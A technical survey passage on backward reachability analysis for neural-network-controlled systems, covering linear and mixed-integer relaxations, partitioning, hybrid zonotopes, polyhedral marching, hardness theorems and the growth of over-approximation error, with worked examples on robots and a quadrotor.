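The second row shows why the bounds should depend on the state. Everett and colleagues pointed out in their work on forward analysis that a constant range allows the policy's most extreme outputs at every state, even though no ordinary policy produces them everywhere.

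Tight input limits can make this unnecessary. When inputs range from −1 to 1, as in the earlier comparison of sets, R̄ is [−4.5, −1.5]. The neuron is inactive throughout that box, so the first relaxation is exact.

### Nonlinear plants

Linear programs cannot contain a term such as v cos θ, the distance that a vehicle with speed v and heading θ travels along one axis. For plants with such terms, Rober and colleagues replace the linear programs with mixed-integer ones in their BReach-MILP algorithm. It uses OVERT, which rewrites the plant's equations so that each nonlinear operation involves a single variable. OVERT then encloses each curve between piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds, to within a tolerance set by the user. The integer variables indicate which piece of each bound applies.

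Once a program contains integers, it can also represent a ReLU network exactly. For an unstable neuron with input y between a and b and output z, the encoding adds a variable q that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ bq, z ≤ y − a(1 − q).

Setting q = 1 forces z = y, and setting q = 0 forces z = 0. If q could take fractional values, the constraints would enclose the graph in a triangle. Its top edge is CROWN's upper line, and its lower edges are z = 0 and z = y.

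The version for linear plants models the plant exactly and approximates the network, while the version for nonlinear plants approximates the plant and models the network exactly. Both lose more accuracy by returning axis-aligned boxes, which fit slanted or curved sets badly.

The exact encoding can be slow to solve because a network with 40 unstable neurons has up to 2⁴⁰ combinations of q, about a trillion. Solvers usually rule out most of them early, but they aren't guaranteed to. To keep the programs small, BReach-MILP applies OVERT over all of X only to find R̄, then applies it again over R̄ alone, where the same tolerance takes fewer pieces. The mixed-integer version also requires piecewise-linear activation functions, whereas the linear version accepts any that CROWN can bound, including smooth functions such as the sigmoid.

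### Cutting the box into cells

Because R̄ ignores the policy, it is often much larger than the set the analyst wants, and affine bounds over a large box are loose. The usual remedy is to cut R̄ into cells, relax the network over each cell separately and enclose the results. After the first round, the number of linear programs is

2 × (state dimensions) × (cells) × (steps).

For a fixed number of cells, the number of programs per step grows linearly with the dimension. But if each axis is divided into a fixed number of slices, the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. Five slices per axis make 25 cells in two dimensions and 15,625 in six, which raises the number of programs per step from 100 to 187,500.

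The position of a cut matters as much as the number of cuts. In the example, a single cut at zero makes the relaxation exact. On [−8, 0] the neuron is inactive, which gives [−4, −2]. On [0, 8] it is active and the state never moves, so the program has no solution and the cell can be discarded. A cut at 2 leaves the kink inside the left-hand cell and gives a looser interval of about [−4, −1.33].

Rober and colleagues place the cuts with a procedure called guided partitioning. It samples random states from R̄, simulates them and draws a box Q around those that reach the target. Any box that contains the true set must contain Q, so cutting inside Q cannot help. The procedure repeatedly splits the cell that extends furthest from Q, keeping all the samples that reach the target on one side. It stops splitting a cell once the cell is very small or the constraints rule out reaching the target from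 any state in it. The samples affect only where the cuts fall, so the result is sound even if they miss part of the true set.

On a double integrator, whose state is a position and a velocity and whose input is an acceleration, guided partitioning took two seconds to match the accuracy of a 100-by-100 uniform grid. A 12-by-12 uniform grid took five seconds and was less accurate. Even the finest grid left some error because the method returns boxes.

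### Shrinking the domain

Repeating the relaxation, like using cells, can narrow the range over which the network needs bounds. Because P̄₁ is smaller than R̄ and still contains every state that leads to the target, the analysis can relax the network again over P̄₁, compute a new set, and repeat. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) bases its algorithm on this loop. The last row of the table shows one round. Over [−4, 0] the neuron is inactive, so the policy is exactly zero and the set shrinks from [−4, 0] to [−4, −2].

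Each round keeps the previous round's constraints, so the sets can only shrink and never exclude a dangerous state. They may not shrink to the true set, because some neurons in a larger network usually stay unstable. When the algorithm kept the old boxes and linear programs, the gains on the double integrator stopped after five rounds.

DRIP goes further by replacing the boxes with polytopes. Write the target as the set of states with Hx ≤ h, where each row of H describes one flat side. CROWN can bound the whole closed loop at once, plant and policy together, in exactly these directions. It produces a matrix M and a vector m such that

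Mx(t) + m ≤ Hx(t+1)

for every x(t) in the current domain. If x(t+1) lies in the target, the right-hand side is at most h, so x(t) must satisfy Mx(t) ≤ h − m. These inequalities describe a polytope directly, without a linear program for each side, and their directions come from the target instead of the coordinate axes.

The next relaxation should cover that polytope rather than a box around it. Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, with non-negative weights that sum to one. DRIP adds a layer to the front of the network that turns such weights into a state, and CROWN then works on the weights. The set of allowed weights is convenient because the minimum of a linear function over it is the function's smallest coefficient.

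On the double integrator, with a policy of two hidden layers of five neurons, these changes reduced the relative excess area of the final set 371-fold compared with BReach-LP, in a similar time of about 0.3 seconds.

Computation grows with the number of sides. With two state variables and five rounds per step, a polytope can have 24 sides after one step, 124 after two and 624 after three. In higher dimensions, the number of corners can grow even faster. Enclosing the polytope in a simpler shape after each step can limit this growth, but Everett and colleagues did not need to do so for the two systems they tested. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) omits DRIP from its ten-step comparison because DRIP's implementation became numerically unstable over that many steps.

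### Unions of polytopes

BReach-LP and related methods find the ranges of the hidden neurons from the domain alone. Kotha and colleagues noticed that the target A also restricts these ranges, because many hidden values cannot lead to a next state in A. Their algorithm, INVPROP, uses this information throughout the network.

In the example, suppose INVPROP needs an upper limit on the neuron's input x, given that the next state 2x − z must be at most −4, where z = max(x, 0). It moves the requirement into the objective with a weight γ ≥ 0 and maximises

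x − γ(2x − z + 4).

For any state that meets the requirement, the bracket is zero or negative, so the expression is at least x. Its maximum is therefore a valid upper limit on x for any γ. Replacing z with its upper line 0.5x + 4 reduces the expression to (1 − 1.5γ)x. Over [−8, 8], the limit is 8 for γ = 0, 2 for γ = 0.5 and 0 for γ = 2/3. When the limit is 0, the neuron is inactive and the relaxation is exact.

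INVPROP searches for good weights by gradient ascent on a GPU. Every weight gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any point and needs no linear-programming solver. However, the range of a neuron in an early layer now depends on the layers after it, so the algorithm must sweep through the network repeatedly. The work grows with the square of the number of layers.

To handle several time steps, Kotha and colleagues chain copies of the closed loop into one deep network; ten steps of the double integrator make a network of 21 layers. Their set for ten steps back took 18 seconds to compute and had 1.46 times the true volume. ReBReach-LP took 43 seconds, and its set had about 4,000 times the true volume.

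A single convex set still fits badly if the true set is curved or in several parts. INVPROP can therefore split the domain, compute a polytope for each piece and return their union. On a toy classifier whose true set was far from convex, using four pieces instead of one reduced the ratio of computed to true volume from 4.39 to 1.14.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) focus on where to cut in *PREMAP*. PREMAP gives each piece a polytope derived from CROWN-style bounds, and uses gradient descent to choose the slopes s of the lower lines to make the polytope as small as possible. It then samples each piece to estimate how much of its polytope is excess, and splits the piece with the most excess. It can cut along a state variable or by whether a particular neuron is on or off. Cutting along state variables works well in low dimensions, but Zhang and colleagues found that they had to cut on neurons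 for larger inputs, such as images. PREMAP's successor, presented in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025), also cuts on neurons for this reason. Both versions can stop at any time with a valid union of polytopes.

Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with an updated INVPROP on three controllers trained by reinforcement learning, the largest with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. PREMAP computed over-approximations in 6 to 50 seconds, while INVPROP took 225 to 361 seconds. PREMAP's unions were tighter for two of the controllers. For the third, which balances a pole on a cart, INVPROP's union had 1.12 times the true volume and PREMAP's had 1.24 times, but PREMAP was set to stop once the ratio reached 1.25.

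This comparison involves only the network, so it covers the states that make the controller choose a particular action, such as pushing the cart left, rather than the states that lead to a crash. Computing a backward reachable set also requires a model of the plant, which the analyst can attach to the network as Kotha and colleagues did.

Computing such sets with proof remains hard even with better cuts. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. They instead use random decision trees to propose regions and give statistical guarantees, rather than a proof, of how pure and complete the regions are.

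### A robot that can pass on either side

The first demonstrations used small simulated vehicles, including the ground robot from the earlier comparison with forward analysis. The robot's policy sets its velocity along each of the two axes and has two hidden layers of 10 neurons. Rober and colleagues trained the policy on 100,000 samples of a hand-designed vector field that steers around a two-unit-wide square obstacle at the origin. The robot starts in a unit square centred at (−5, 0), and the horizon is nine one-second steps.

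Forward analysis took 0.5 seconds and failed because its boxes had to cover the routes on both sides of the obstacle. HyBReach-LP took 2.0 seconds with 12 guided cells and certified the policy. When the starting square moves up one unit, every run passes above the obstacle and forward analysis also succeeds.

Rober and colleagues argue that splitting the starting square would work only if the split exactly followed the learned boundary between "go above" and "go below", which is hard to locate. This overstates the difficulty. A ReLU network is continuous, so a small enough cell stays small over nine steps, even if it straddles the boundary, and the box around it can miss the obstacle. The analyst would need very fine cells near a boundary whose position is unknown, which is possible but may take a lot of computation.

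Rober and colleagues also retrained the policy with a deliberate fault that sends the robot towards the obstacle from states along one diagonal. The fifth and sixth backward sets then overlapped the starting square, so the method correctly did not certify the policy as safe. Simulated runs reached the obstacle in six seconds.

DRIP later produced a stronger result for the original policy. After 15 rounds of refinement, with the obstacle split into four cells, the one-step backward set lay entirely inside the obstacle. The tube therefore never grows beyond the obstacle, so one backward step is enough to certify that no trajectory starting outside the obstacle will be inside it at any later sampling time. The guarantee doesn't cover the motion between sampling times, which are one second apart.

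A nonlinear version of the robot takes speed and heading as inputs. BReach-MILP certified it for nine steps from the same side of the obstacle, but the backward sets unexpectedly moved steadily to the right. This meant that a robot on the far side, which should have been driving away, could turn round and hit the obstacle. Simulations from the first of these sets confirmed that this could happen.

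Rober and colleagues traced the fault to how they had represented angles. The policy's headings ran from 0 to 2π, and both ends of that range point right. In the training data, headings were near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. A continuous network cannot jump from one to the other, so somewhere in between it must output π, which points left. If the headings had run from −π to π, the same fault would have appeared on the left of the obstacle, where the robot starts, and the system would have been unsafe. The fault was visible in the shape of the sets but not in the certificate, which was correct for the starting states it covered.

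### The six-dimensional quadrotor

The largest system in these early papers is a quadrotor with three position and three velocity variables. The model is linear and treats each axis as a separate double integrator, so it leaves out tilting and rotor dynamics. The policy has two hidden layers of 20 neurons and must keep the quadrotor from hitting a cube-shaped obstacle. A uniform partition needed at least five slices per axis to prove safety. Rober and colleagues then added their improvements one at a time.

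| Configuration of HyBReach-LP | Time |
|---|---|
| Uniform partition, 15,625 cells | 3,796 s |
| Also sets up similar programs together | 2,064 s |
| Also skips programs that cannot enlarge the box | 1,365 s |
| Guided partition instead of uniform | 28 s |

Most of the 136-fold speedup comes from the guided partition, which was limited to 750 cells. The intended horizon was six steps, but the analysis could stop after one because the first backward set already lay inside the unsafe set, as in the DRIP result for the ground robot. The experiment therefore shows that the method can handle six dimensions, but not that it stays accurate over six steps.

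Kotha and colleagues ran INVPROP on the same plant without any cells. They report a box 257 times smaller than the one ReBReach-LP computed with 15,625 cells, although the volumes they list, 0.0000249 and 0.064, differ by a factor of about 2,570. INVPROP took 214 seconds and ReBReach-LP took 662.

In both quadrotor experiments, a state is in the unsafe set only if the quadrotor is at the obstacle's position and its speed is at most one unit per second along each axis. The proof therefore does not rule out a crash in which the quadrotor is moving faster than that along at least one axis.

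## Exact backward sets from hybrid zonotopes and polyhedra

Relaxations and boxes both add states outside the backward set, which can cause false alarms. With a linear plant and a ReLU policy, an analysis can avoid adding these states. The closed loop is piecewise linear, so if the unsafe set has flat sides, every backward set is a finite union of polytopes. Some methods describe this union with a single algebraic expression, called a hybrid zonotope, while others list the polytopes individually.

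### From zonotopes to hybrid zonotopes

A zonotope is a set of the form

{c + Gξ : every |ξᵢ| ≤ 1}.

The vector c is the centre, the columns of G are the generators, and the ξᵢ are coefficients. If the centre is the origin and the generators are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the first generator alone gives a line segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). Sliding the segment up and down along the second generator gives a square. Sliding the square diagonally along the third gives a hexagon with corners (2, 2), (2, 0), (0, −2), (−2, −2), (−2, 0) and (0, 2).

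Zonotopes suit forward analysis because multiplying every point of a zonotope {c + Gξ} by a matrix M gives {Mc + MGξ}, a zonotope with the same number of generators. Computing one step of a linear system therefore takes one matrix multiplication, however many corners the set has.

Backward analysis also needs intersections, because a state must lie in the region X of realistic states and its successor must lie in the target. The intersection of two zonotopes is often not a zonotope. For example, if a small square lies inside a large tilted square except for one corner, their intersection is a pentagon, which cannot be a zonotope because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre.

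A constrained zonotope solves this by adding linear equations Aξ = b that the coefficients must satisfy. If the cut leaves the part of the square [−1, 1]² where ξ₁ + ξ₂ ≤ 1, the equation ξ₁ + ξ₂ = −0.5 + 1.5ξ₃ enforces this limit with a third coefficient that does not move the point. As ξ₃ runs from −1 to 1, the right-hand side runs from −2 to 1. To intersect two constrained zonotopes, one keeps both lists of coefficients and adds equations that make both lists describe the same point.

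Constrained zonotopes are convex, but a backward set may curve inward or consist of several separate parts. Hybrid zonotopes can represent such sets because they restrict some of the coefficients to −1 or 1. For example, with one ordinary coefficient ξ and one binary coefficient s, the expression 2s + ξ describes two intervals, [−3, −1] and [1, 3]. With n binary coefficients, a hybrid zonotope can describe a union of up to 2ⁿ convex pieces.

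### A network written as a set

*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) represents the policy by its graph, the set of all pairs (x, u) with u = π(x). The graph of a single ReLU neuron is two line segments that meet at the origin, which the paper represents as a hybrid zonotope with four continuous coefficients and one binary coefficient.

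The doubling example, with plant 2x + u and policy −max(x, 0), has only one neuron. Over the region [−8, 8], its input x and output z are

x = 4 − 4p − 4q − 4s, z = 4 − 4q,

subject to p + p′ + s = 1 and q + q′ − s = 1. Here p, p′, q and q′ lie between −1 and 1, and s is −1 or 1. If s = 1, the second equation forces q = 1, so z = 0 and x runs from −8 to 0. This is the inactive neuron. If s = −1, the first equation forces p = 1, so z = x, and both run from 0 to 8.

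The next state is 2x − z, and the unsafe set [−8, −4] consists of the points −6 + 2r with r between −1 and 1. Going back one step takes one more equation:

4 − 8p − 4q − 8s = −6 + 2r.

The backward set contains the values of x that are still possible. With s = 1, they form the interval [−4, −2]. With s = −1, the equation would need q to be at least 2, which is not allowed, so the exact backward set is [−4, −2]. If s could take any value between −1 and 1, the same equations would give [−4, 0], the set that affine bounds over [−8, 8] produced.

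For a whole network, the construction goes through the layers in order and links each layer's output to the next layer's input. Each neuron adds four continuous coefficients, one binary coefficient and three equations. An earlier construction by Zhang and Xu grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

For a linear plant x(t+1) = Fx(t) + Bu(t), the only equations then needed are those that place Fx + Bu in the target. The one-step set has a closed form, so a formula gives its matrices without solving an optimisation problem. To go back another step, the algorithm uses this set as the new target and adds another copy of the network's coefficients.

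### An exact test for safety

To check the backward sets against the permitted starting states X₀, the analyst solves a mixed-integer linear program for each step. The program minimises the largest absolute value among the continuous coefficients, subject to all the equations and the requirement that the coefficients describe the same point in both sets. If the minimum exceeds 1, the sets have no point in common.

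Zhang, Zhang and Xu show that the system avoids the unsafe set at steps 1 to T if and only if the minimum exceeds 1 at each of those steps. This assumes that no run leaves X. A failed test therefore means that an unsafe run exists, which would not follow if the sets were over-approximations. The solver's coefficients give the run's starting state.

They tested the method on two linear systems over five steps. Both policies have hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons and imitate a model predictive controller.

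| System | State variables | Binary coefficients at step 5 | Time to build the sets | Time to check safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 85 | 0.045 s | 0.64 s |
| Ground robot | 4 | 95 | 0.012 s | 0.75 s |

The double integrator has 85 binary coefficients, one for each of 17 neurons in each of five steps. The 17 include two extra neurons that clip the input to its permitted range. Building the sets is fast because it only involves filling in matrices. The hard part is finding which of the 2⁸⁵ combinations satisfy the equations, which is left to the solver.

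The exact sets certified the double integrator as safe. BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP, which took 1.2 and 11.7 seconds to compute their sets, both raised false alarms. Zhang, Zhang and Xu ran both methods with default settings, so a finer partition might have removed the false alarms.

The paper's preprint uses a longer horizon but a smaller network. Zhang, Zhang and Xu trained a 12-neuron network to imitate a damped pendulum and built its backward sets for 50 steps in 0.89 seconds. Polyhedral marching, an algorithm that lists the polytopes one by one, took 69.8 seconds to produce the same sets. The comparison is biased towards hybrid zonotopes because they still need a solver to determine which pieces exist, while a list of polytopes is ready to plot or measure. The five-step set had 60 binary coefficients, but only 31 of the 2⁶⁰ combinations gave a polytope.

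### Nonlinear plants

Hybrid zonotopes have flat faces, so they cannot represent the curved backward sets of most nonlinear plants exactly. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems With Nonlinear Plant Models* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) keeps the exact graph of the ReLU policy but encloses the plant's graph in a union of polytopes, so the backward sets it computes are over-approximations.

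One way to enclose a curve is to join points on it with straight lines and widen them everywhere by the largest error. Another is to use OVERT, whose upper and lower bounds come closer together near the chosen points. With ten points, both methods need nine binary coefficients per curve. OVERT needs 36 continuous coefficients instead of 22, but it usually gives a tighter enclosure.

The algorithm then encloses the plant again over a smaller domain, as DRIP does for the network. This domain is a box around the states and inputs that remain possible at each step. In tests on a Duffing oscillator, a two-variable system with a cubic term, one round removed most of the excess and further rounds made no difference. The method also accepts smooth activation functions such as tanh, but then it must also enclose the policy's graph.

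### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network carries a memory from step to step, so its output depends on past states as well as the present one. The backward set cannot be computed one step at a time, because a state without its memory does not determine its successor. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) instead computes the set of all pairs (first state, state at step t), with the memory initially at zero. Selecting the pairs whose later state is unsafe and keeping the first state of each gives the exact backward set.

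Their method also lets the user limit the number of binary coefficients, which only unstable neurons need. The algorithm ranks the unstable neurons of all layers and steps by the area −ab/2 of the triangle that encloses a neuron's graph when its input ranges from a to b. It gives the available coefficients to the neurons with the largest triangles and relaxes the rest to their triangles. Raising the limit can only shrink the sets, and they become exact once every unstable neuron has a coefficient.

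The test system, two carts connected by springs and dampers, has four state variables. A network with 4 memory units imitates the carts, and another with 8 imitates their controller. With a small initial set, only nine neurons were unstable by the fifth step, so nine binary coefficients were enough for exact forward sets.

This is also why Zhang and Xu generally recommend forward analysis for proving safety. Forward sets start from X₀, which is usually small, whereas backward sets need pairs that cover all of X, and a larger region tends to leave more neurons unstable. They find backward sets more useful after a proof has failed, for identifying the starting states that lead to danger and the resulting unsafe runs.

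### Marching through the linear regions

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) lists the pieces explicitly. It starts at an arbitrary state, runs the network and records which neurons are active. While this pattern stays the same, each neuron's input is a linear function of the state. The states that share the pattern therefore satisfy one linear inequality per neuron, and together these inequalities describe a polyhedron.

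Linear programs find the inequalities that form each polyhedron's faces. Crossing a face switches the activation of the neurons whose inputs change sign there, which gives the activation pattern of the neighbouring polyhedron. The algorithm moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has visited every polyhedron.

Within one region the network computes Cx + d, for a fixed matrix C and vector d. If the target consists of the outputs y with Hy ≤ h, the states that lead to it satisfy

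HCx ≤ h − Hd,

together with the inequalities of the region. The calculation never inverts C, so the singular matrices that prevent a network from running in reverse cause no difficulty here. In the doubling example, the closed loop is 2x on the region x ≤ 0 and x on the region x ≥ 0. The left-hand region contributes [−4, −2] and the right-hand one contributes nothing.

Vincent and Schwager apply polyhedral marching to closed loops in which a ReLU network also models the plant, so Zhang, Zhang and Xu's description of the method as suitable only for networks in isolation is too narrow. A linear plant would be even easier to handle because, on a bounded region, neurons that are always active can carry the state through the network unchanged, which makes the whole loop one ReLU network.

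Because the algorithm works region by region, it can stop as soon as it finds a dangerous one. Vincent and Schwager tested it on single decisions, rather than whole flights, by four networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons, and should never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For two of the networks, the algorithm found a violation in 0.01 seconds, compared with 5 to 7 seconds for the fastest earlier exact method. The other two satisfied the property, and proving this took 20 and 32 seconds, about twice as long as with the earlier method.

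Matoba and Fleuret's *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* also uses exact sets to check that a network's decisions are as intended. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) compares exact sets with under-approximations on nine collision-avoidance networks with 21 hidden neurons each. The exact sets needed 131 polytopes on average, while the under-approximations needed 12 and were 564 times faster to compute, but an under-approximation cannot certify avoidance.

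### Invertible loops

If a backward set is known to be connected, the algorithm can start at one state in the set and extend the search only from regions that contain part of it, which can avoid much of the search. A backward set is connected when the target is connected and the closed loop is a homeomorphism, a continuous map with a continuous inverse.

Individual ReLU layers are usually not invertible, but the closed loop can be. In the doubling example, the closed loop has slope 2 on one side of zero and slope 1 on the other, so no two states have the same successor. In higher dimensions, Vincent and Schwager test invertibility by checking the signs of certain determinants in every region. Several networks passed this test without special training, which surprised them.

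One of these networks models a van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test system. Over ten steps it has 33,946 regions, but the search needed only 2,735 of them and took 1 minute instead of 16.

The largest example is a taxiing aircraft that steers by camera. Its state is its distance from the centreline and its heading. Networks model the camera image, the controller and the aircraft's motion, together forming a loop with 93,298 regions. Listing the regions took 44 hours. Vincent and Schwager then worked back 51 steps from two stable positions, merging polyhedra where possible, and found starting states from which the aircraft is certain to settle at one of those positions. The result is exact only for the networks, which approximate the real camera and aircraft.

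### How many pieces there are

A network with N neurons has at most 2ᴺ activation patterns, and each time step multiplies the number of possible patterns. A policy with 40 neurons has up to 2²⁰⁰ patterns over five steps, or about 10⁶⁰. Most of these patterns never occur, because the same few state variables determine all the neurons' inputs. Vincent and Schwager cite evidence that Nⁿ is a better estimate for a network with n inputs. Their own networks had even fewer regions.

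| Network with two inputs | Neurons | 2ᴺ | N² | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 20 | 1,048,576 | 400 | 166 |
| Van der Pol, one step | 40 | about 10¹² | 1,600 | 248 |
| Van der Pol, ten steps | 400 | about 10¹²⁰ | 160,000 | 33,946 |

The estimate explains why exact methods can handle dozens of steps with two state variables but scale poorly to larger systems. For the 40-neuron policy over five steps, Nⁿ is 40,000 with two state variables and 64 trillion with six.

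Exact sets have often served as a reference for faster methods on very small networks. Zhang and colleagues, who developed PREMAP, trained a network with only 20 hidden neurons for a parking task so that they could compute the exact sets for comparison.

### What the hardness theorems cover

A better encoding is unlikely to avoid exponential running time in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying a single pass through a ReLU network, with linear constraints on input and output, is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because one linear program can confirm a correctly guessed activation pattern.

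To see why it is hard, consider 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The output

max(0, 2A − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2A)

equals 1 only if A is exactly 0 or 1. For such inputs, the output max(0, C − A − B) is zero unless A and B are false and C is true, which is the only way to break the clause. Some input therefore makes every output of the first kind 1 and every output of the second kind 0 exactly when the clauses have a solution. One hidden layer is enough for this.

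The theorem also extends to closed loops. Chaining T copies of a linear plant and its ReLU policy gives a network about T times as large, so deciding whether an unsafe run exists within T steps is also in NP. The problem is hard even for one step, because the plant's next state may be the policy's output.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case as problems grow, and does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify. The networks in this proof also need one input for every variable in the clauses, so the proof does not rule out fast methods for systems with two or three state variables.

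With no limit on the number of steps, reachability for piecewise-affine systems is undecidable even with two state variables. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon showed in *Computability with Low-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (1994) that repeating a two-dimensional piecewise-affine map can simulate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide, for every such map, whether a run from a given point ever reaches a given target. The simulation stores the machine's tape in the digits of the two state variables, so it needs unlimited precision. Schilling and Zimmermann later proved undecidability directly for ReLU policies, using counters that can grow without limit. Neither proof covers a system whose plant and policy both run in fixed-precision arithmetic. Such a system has finitely many states, although usually far too many to search.

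These theorems also limit what exact backward sets can achieve. Given enough time and memory, an exact method finds any unsafe starting state, and it can certify a safe one for all time if the tube stops growing. If one of these always happened, the reachability problem would be decidable, so some systems must have a safe starting state and a tube that never stops growing. The doubling example is one such system, so proving that a run from 0.5 is safe forever requires the separate observation that positive states never move.

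## How error grows over many steps

With more than a few state variables, exact sets usually require too much computation, so the analysis must work back from an approximation of the previous set. Any extra states the approximation adds at one step then become part of the target for the next.

An over-approximation that is too large can only cause false alarms, but a wrong model of the plant can make the certificate false, even if every set is exact for that model.

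### Errors in the model

In the doubling example, the plant is 2x + u, the policy is −max(x, 0) and the unsafe set is [−8, −4]. In this model, a run that starts in [0.5, 1] never moves, so the exact backward sets certify a start at 0.5 for every horizon. Suppose the real plant also drifts by −0.1 at every step. A run from 0.5 then reaches 0 after five steps. From there the policy outputs 0, so the state doubles and drifts by −0.1 at each step. It passes through −0.1, −0.3, −0.7, −1.5 and −3.1, and at step eleven it reaches −6.3, inside the unsafe set.

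If the model's next state is never wrong by more than ε, the analyst can account for the error by adding a disturbance d from the set [−ε, ε] to the next state. Every run of the real system is then a run of the model under some sequence of disturbances, so a certificate for the model also holds for the real system. The error may be constant, random or dependent on the state, because the backward sets allow for every sequence. The limit ε has to hold at every state a run can visit. The analyst can estimate ε from test data but cannot prove the limit that way.

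Allowing for error makes the set larger at every step, because the analysis widens the target by ε on each side before stepping back. With ε = 0.5, the two-step set in the example grows from [−2, −1] to [−2.375, −0.625]. By the fifth step, the set extends up to 0.9375 and overlaps the starting set [0.5, 1]. This overlap is dangerous if the error can be −0.5 at every step, because the run from 0.5 then passes through 0, −0.5, −1.5 and −3.5 to −7.5. If the real error is never negative, the cautious error bound has prevented the engineer from getting a valid certificate. With ε = 0.1, the analysis would certify ten steps and fail at the eleventh, which is when the drifting plant crashes.

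### Where looseness comes from

Rober and colleagues name two sources of looseness in their sets: relaxing the network or the plant, and enclosing the results in boxes.

In the doubling example, relaxing the network to affine bounds over the region [−8, 8] put the next state between 1.5x − 4 and 2x, which gave the one-step set [−4, 0] instead of [−4, −2]. Suppose the analysis keeps these bounds and takes [−4, 0] as its new target. The two-step set then contains every state with 1.5x − 4 ≤ 0 and 2x ≥ −4, which gives [−2, 8/3] instead of the true set [−2, −1]. The starting set [0.5, 1] is safe forever, but it lies inside the computed set, so the analysis raises a false alarm after only two steps.

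| Steps back | True set | Computed set | Excess length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−4, −2] | [−4, 0] | 2 |
| 2 | [−2, −1] | [−2, 2.67] | 3.67 |
| 3 | [−1, −0.5] | [−1, 4.44] | 4.94 |
| 4 | [−0.5, −0.25] | [−0.5, 5.63] | 5.88 |

Some of the excess at step two comes from step one. The exact predecessors of [−4, 0] are [−2, 0], so the first step's excess of 2 shrinks to 1 at the second step. Relaxing the network a second time adds the remaining 2.67. Better bounds at the second step could remove the 2.67 but not the 1, which comes from excess already in the target.

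A larger set can also make the next relaxation looser, because the bounds must hold over more states. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) gives an example from forward analysis using Polar, a tool that encloses the network in a polynomial plus an error interval. Between the third and fourth time steps, the network's error interval grew from ±0.98 to ±4.47, while the plant's grew from ±0.17 to ±0.46.

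### Boxes around a turning set

Replacing a convex set with its bounding box adds no error in one dimension, where every convex set is an interval. In two dimensions, it can make an analysis useless even if nothing else introduces error.

Suppose a plant rotates every state by 45° around the origin at each step, and its unsafe set is the square [−1, 1]². One step back, the true set is the same square rotated by 45°, and the smallest axis-aligned box around it has sides √2 times as long. If the analysis rotates this box back another 45° and encloses the result in a new box, the sides grow by another factor of √2. After eight steps, the true set has rotated 360° and is the original square again, but the computed box is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area.

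Smaller turns don't help. A plant that turns by 10° per step needs 36 steps for a full circle, and by then the box is about 200 times as wide as the square.

This is the wrapping effect. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) uses the term more broadly, for over-approximation error that accumulates over time, and warns that a network in the loop makes the problem worse. Enclosing the turning square in a zonotope or a general polytope adds no such error, because these shapes can turn with it.

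### A bound on the growth

Let eₖ be the largest distance from any point of the computed set P̄ₖ to the true set Pₖ. Its growth depends on two numbers, r and M. The most error that a single step can add is r, measured by how far P̄ₖ extends beyond the exact predecessors of P̄ₖ₋₁. M is the most that the backward map can stretch distances, so two states a distance s apart have predecessors at most Ms apart. This assumes that each state in the region has exactly one predecessor.

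Take any point of P̄ₖ. It lies within r of a state x whose successor is in P̄ₖ₋₁. That successor is within eₖ₋₁ of some state in Pₖ₋₁, whose own predecessor belongs to Pₖ and is at most M eₖ₋₁ from x. Therefore

eₖ ≤ M eₖ₋₁ + r.

The target is exact, so e₀ = 0. Applying the inequality k times gives r(1 + M + M² + … + Mᵏ⁻¹), and summing the series gives

eₖ ≤ r(Mᵏ − 1)/(M − 1) for M ≠ 1.

If M = 1, the bound is simply rk. With r = 0.01, the three cases look very different.

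| Expansion M | Bound after 5 steps | Bound after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 66 |

Treating r as constant makes the formula optimistic. Rotating a square doesn't stretch it, so M = 1, but the error still grows exponentially because each new box adds error in proportion to its own size.

The assumption of a single predecessor also matters. If a policy steers a whole region of states to one point, even a tiny excess that includes that point adds the entire region at the next step, and no finite M can describe that growth.

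### Stable loops

Many controllers are meant to be stable, which often means they pull nearby runs together. If the closed loop is x(t+1) = (2/3)x(t), the distance between two runs shrinks by a third at each step. Going backward, it grows by half at each step, so M = 1.5. Forward analysis of the same loop multiplies old errors by 2/3, and with r = 0.01 its error never exceeds 0.03.

Mitchell concluded in 2007 that systems with strong forward contraction are likely to be numerically ill-conditioned for backward reachability, meaning that tiny errors can grow large enough to dominate the result. The same applies to systems that jump between modes, if the jumps bring nearby states together. This ill-conditioning comes from the backward set itself, so running a forward algorithm on the time-reversed system does not avoid it.

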